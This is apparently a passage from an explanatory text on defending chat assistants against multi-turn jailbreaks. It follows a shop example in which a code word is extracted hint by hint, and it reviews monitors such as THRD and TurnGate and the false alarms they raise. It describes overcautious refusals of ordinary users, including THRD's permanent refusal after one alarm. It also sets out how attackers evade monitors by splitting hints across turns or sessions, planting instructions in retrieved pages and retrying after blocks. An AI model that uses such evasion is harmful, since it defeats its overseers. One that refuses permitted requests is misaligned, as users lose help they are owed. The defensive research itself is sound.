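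Training a model to resist gradual escalation is harder, because the developer has to decide how the model should respond before anyone has asked for anything forbidden. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) separates the turn that delivers the harmful output from the earlier turns that prepare for it, and trains the model on safer replies to both. Multi-turn and single-message attacks both succeeded less often with this training than with a version that left out the preparatory turns, and the model kept its general abilities. But a preparatory question often looks the same as an honest one, so a model trained this way may also refuse ordinary users.

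Two other methods train the model to judge the conversation before it answers. *TRACE* (2026) trains it to pick out warning signs in the dialogue so far, score two hypotheses about the user's aim and choose an action. A model trained with *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses in writing what the user really wants and commits to complying or refusing before writing the reply. In one version, it can also redirect the user safely without refusing outright. This order may help because a language model continues its own text, and a written decision to refuse comes right before the reply, as a reminder would.

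*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a second model, trained on conversations labelled by people, to look for malicious aims. When this moderator finds one, it warns the chat model. The paper reports that the warnings reduced the attack success rate by 51.2 per cent and left the chat model about as capable as before. The chat model still has to act on the warning, and a determined attacker may be able to influence whether it does.

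### Keeping the secret out of the model

The shop would do better to follow the advice of Serpa and colleagues and leave the code word out of the system prompt. A customer types the code at the checkout, and the shop's server compares it with the stored one. The assistant never receives the word, so it can't reveal it except by a lucky guess, however long the conversation runs.

Suppose staff also want to check codes in the chat. The shop can give the assistant a tool that reports only whether a code is valid. A patient customer could then try one word after another, so the tool has to limit the number of tries. With five tries and 10,000 equally likely words, the chance of a correct guess is 0.05 per cent. The limit holds whatever the customer persuades the assistant to do, because the server counts the tries.

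Systems outside the model can also enforce rules for many actions. A payment system can reject refunds above a set amount, and a mail server can reject addresses outside the company. In Chen's tests, agents broke a rule against external email after a summary deleted the rule, but a mail server would still have enforced it.

An operator can't use this method to withhold dangerous knowledge that the model learned in training. Withholding that knowledge requires a monitor that can interpret text.

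### What a monitor can observe

Suppose the staff code word is "maple", it is still in the system prompt, and the shop has also forbidden hints. A customer learns in the first turn that the word has five letters, in the second that it is a kind of tree, and in the third that it names the leaf on a country's flag. After the first turn, the customer refers to the code word only as "it".

| Turn | What a turn-level monitor receives | What a session-level monitor receives |
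|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code word has five letters | The code word has five letters |
| 2 | "It" is a tree | The code word has five letters and is a tree |
| 3 | "It" names the leaf on a flag | The code word is a five-letter tree whose leaf is on a flag |

A turn-level monitor could mark the first turn as suspicious, but the other two look like a quiz about trees and flags. A session-level monitor has enough information to work out the word, but it still has to combine the hints.

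Averaging a score for each turn wouldn't do that, because three mild turns have a mild average. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that reaches the same conclusion about averages in general. The monitor may also need to read more than the two sides of the chat. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that attackers can plant instructions in material the model retrieves, such as a web page, and a check on the user's message alone would miss them.

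A monitor can read the whole session so far while it is still in progress. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues recommend that monitors report how much they observe and the earliest point when they could have identified the attacker's aim. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a monitor for image generators reads all of a user's requests in order before the generator produces each new picture. It caught most of the hateful stories that users had split into innocent-looking panels, with very few false alarms.

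### THRD, which needs no training

Ma and colleagues built THRD from prompts to existing language models and a scoring formula, so an operator can add it without training anything. At each turn, it works as follows:

1. An assessor gives the user's latest message a risk score R from 1 to 5.
2. An analyser reads the conversation history and judges it safe or unsafe, looking for role-play, increasingly sensitive topics and steps that build towards a harmful aim.
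3. An evaluator judges whether the model's reply could help someone do harm. It runs only in some circumstances, for example when R is in the middle range.
4. A formula combines the score with the two judgements, and the result decides how the model may respond.

The combined score is

F = R + [1 − (R − 1)/4] × H,

where H is zero if the previous turn's judgements of the history and the reply were both clean, and larger if one or both were not. If the score has not fallen over three turns in a row, THRD adds a penalty. Up to 2.0 the model answers normally, and up to 3.5 it answers under extra safety instructions. Above 3.5 it refuses, and it then refuses everything else in that conversation.

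The bracket shrinks as R rises, so the history counts most when the latest message looks harmless. Suppose a suspicious history gives an H of 2.4 (an invented value). A message with R = 2 then scores 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8, and the model refuses, though it would answer the same message normally after a clean history. A message with R = 5 scores 5 after either history.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the success rate of X-Teaming from 100 to 4.0 per cent, far lower than either of the single-turn defences did. On Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 86.7 to 1.6 per cent. Removing the history analyser raised it to 26.1 per cent, and removing the assessor of single messages raised it to 25.4 per cent, so THRD needs both. Removing the permanent refusal raised it to 5.2 per cent, which suggests that some attackers recover from a refusal if the conversation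 continues.

THRD's first refusal came at turn 1 in only 18 per cent of the attacks on Qwen and 29 per cent of those on Llama. Most of the other first refusals came at turn 2, and nearly all had come by turn 3. These attacks were therefore detectable within a few turns. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attack would be harder to detect if it spread its aim over many more turns or was designed specifically to defeat THRD.

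The system is also slow. On a single consumer graphics card, its modules took about 15 seconds per turn for Qwen and 22 for Llama, mostly to analyse the history. Few customers would wait that long for an answer to a simple question about the shop's opening hours. THRD also can't intercept a reply that contains the code word, because the evaluator's verdict on a reply counts only at the next turn. It is therefore better at preventing harm that accumulates over several replies than at protecting a secret that one reply can give away.

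### TurnGate, which checks each reply before delivery

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called TurnGate that checks the model's reply before the user sees it. TurnGate receives the earlier conversation, the user's latest message and the proposed reply, then passes or blocks the reply.

TurnGate is designed to block at the first turn where the reply would complete the information a capable person needs to cause harm. In the maple example, that is turn 3. Blocking at turn 1 would refuse a customer who knows almost nothing, and blocking at turn 4 would be too late. The right turn also depends on the assistant's replies, since the same three questions would have been harmless if the assistant had declined to give the third hint.

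Shen and colleagues used an automated attacker to produce 8,000 harmful dialogues about chemistry and computer security, and labelled the turn that completed each one. They added 8,000 harmless dialogues that use similar technical language. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first on the labelled turns and then with rewards for passing harmless replies and blocking at the labelled turn. They penalised it for missing that turn, for blocking a harmless dialogue, and for blocking too early, with a smaller penalty the closer an early block was to the labelled turn.

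These are the results on dialogues that TurnGate had not been trained on:

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful: blocked at the right turn | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2, whole dialogue | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
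| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

The ready-made safety classifiers Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard received the conversation history, the latest message and the proposed reply. Llama Guard still missed nearly every harmful dialogue. A monitor can therefore process the whole conversation and still fail to detect harm that emerges from the messages combined.

This comparison is clearer evidence for the value of training than for the value of reading the model's replies, which Shen and colleagues stress. Without special training, GPT-5.2 missed more harmful dialogues when given the replies than when given only the user's messages, although it also blocked fewer harmless ones. To isolate the effect of the replies, the researchers would have to train a second TurnGate on the user's messages alone.

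TurnGate did less well outside the subject it had trained on. When it trained on chemistry alone, it missed 50 per cent of the harmful dialogues about computer security, compared with 21 per cent when it trained on computer security. When it trained on computer security alone, it missed 41 per cent of the harmful chemistry dialogues, compared with 12 per cent when it trained on chemistry. Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, but an operator whose risks involve subjects the training didn't cover, such as discount codes, should expect a much weaker monitor than the main results suggest.

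TurnGate also became less effective as the attacker kept trying. In a live test, the attacker could go back and try another route after a block. It achieved 26 per cent of its aims with one round of five tries, and just under 68 per cent with five rounds. If the rounds had been independent, five would have reached 78 per cent. The other defences did worse, but a monitor that blocks one reply and lets the user rephrase still gives a patient attacker more chances.

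### Short rewards, whole conversations

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues reported a surprising result about TurnGate's training. In the original method, the learning signal for the decision at turn i adds up the rewards r from that turn to the last turn T:

Aᵢ = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

In a five-turn conversation, the decision at turn 1 is trained on five rewards. Wei and colleagues also trained versions with a shorter window, including one in which each decision was trained only on its own reward (Aᵢ = rᵢ).

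They compared the versions by F1, which combines two scores. B is the share of harmless dialogues that the monitor passes. S is its score on harmful dialogues, with full credit for blocking at the right turn and part credit for blocking early. For example, a block at turn 3 earns three quarters of a point if the right turn was turn 4. Then

F1 = 2 × B × S / (B + S).

The version trained on current rewards alone reached an F1 of 0.661, compared with 0.664 for the version trained on all the remaining rewards. Longer windows had an advantage when every version blocked at the same confidence level, but it nearly disappeared when Wei and colleagues used separate data to choose the best level for each version. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that level, was 0.810 with current rewards alone and 0.809 with all the remaining rewards.

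Every version of TurnGate read the whole dialogue up to the current turn, both in training and in use, so this doesn't mean that it needs to read only one turn. Wei and colleagues changed only how far later rewards counted towards an earlier decision. Similarly, a teacher can mark a student's answer on chapter 7 separately from the other answers, but the student still needs to have read chapters 1 to 6.

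The labels may explain why the short window is enough. A reward for blocking at turn 3 already reflects what happened at turns 1 and 2, because turn 3 is the right place to block only if those turns supplied the rest of the information. The training also used recorded dialogues, so passing a message couldn't change what the attacker sent next. Later rewards might matter more for a monitor that learns against a live attacker. The comparison used only one dataset and one training run per version.

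### What false alarms cost

Like the judge in a red-team test, a monitor that checks every turn can make an error at each one. If it wrongly flags a harmless turn 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 50-turn conversation is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

To keep that below 1 per cent, the shop would need an error rate of about 0.02 per cent per turn. These figures assume independent errors. In practice, a monitor that rereads the same history will often repeat its mistake, so false alarms would affect fewer conversations but recur repeatedly in some of them.

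Attacks are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose one in 1,000 of these conversations is an attack, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of attacks. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 attacks and flag about 4,900 honest customers, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be real.

THRD has the same trade-off between stopping attacks and accepting harmless requests. When Ma and colleagues set the refusal threshold at its lowest, fewer than 3 per cent of attacks got through, but THRD also flagged nearly all the harmless requests in its test. They conclude that avoiding false alarms is the main difficulty. At the settings they chose, refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.6 to 12.4 per cent on Qwen and from 16.0 to 18.8 per cent on Llama. Many of the false alarms came from single words, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process.

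Those requests are meant to look dangerous, so ordinary customers would trigger fewer refusals. But the test used single requests, so it does not measure the harm done by THRD's permanent refusal. In a real chat, one false alarm at turn 5 would leave the customer without help for the rest of the conversation. TurnGate's 83.4 per cent was measured on whole dialogues and means the monitor interrupted about one in six harmless conversations, although these too resembled the harmful ones.

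The shop can make an alarm less disruptive by holding back one reply or passing the chat to an employee, who needs a quick way to check the alarm. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares the transcript with a fixed list of forbidden patterns after each turn. When it finds a match, it identifies the pattern and the turns involved, so the employee can read three turns instead of 50.

### Linking sessions, and what it costs in privacy

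A session-level monitor fails when the customer collects each hint about the code word in a separate chat. TurnGate, for example, would not block any of these chats, because none would contain enough information to justify it.

To detect an attack spread across sessions, the operator has to know which sessions belong to the same person and keep their contents long enough to compare. Even for a single session, the image monitor in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* requires the provider to store a user's requests in order. If sessions are linked, a customer's questions about a medical product in March could come under review because of something they ask in October.

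Keeping only a risk score for each session would be less intrusive, but it would discard the evidence. Each part of a well-divided request looks harmless and gets a low score, and the scores don't show what the parts have in common. Short summaries would preserve more of the meaning, but they would still be records of what people asked. A time limit on storage protects customers better, but a patient attacker who knows the limit can wait until the earlier records are deleted.

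Linking sessions also increases false alarms. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent per turn, twenty harmless sessions of 50 turns each, or 1,000 turns in total, have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Mistaken links cause more, for example when a family shares one account. An attacker can escape the check by using identities that the provider can't connect, so the loss of privacy mostly affects innocent users.

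This isn't worth doing to protect a discount code, because the shop can take the code out of the system prompt and change it every month without keeping anyone's chats. A provider worried about help with weapons has a stronger case, because it can't remove the knowledge so easily and a single successful attack could do great harm. But it could link only chats on the few subjects where combined answers are dangerous, and delete the rest.
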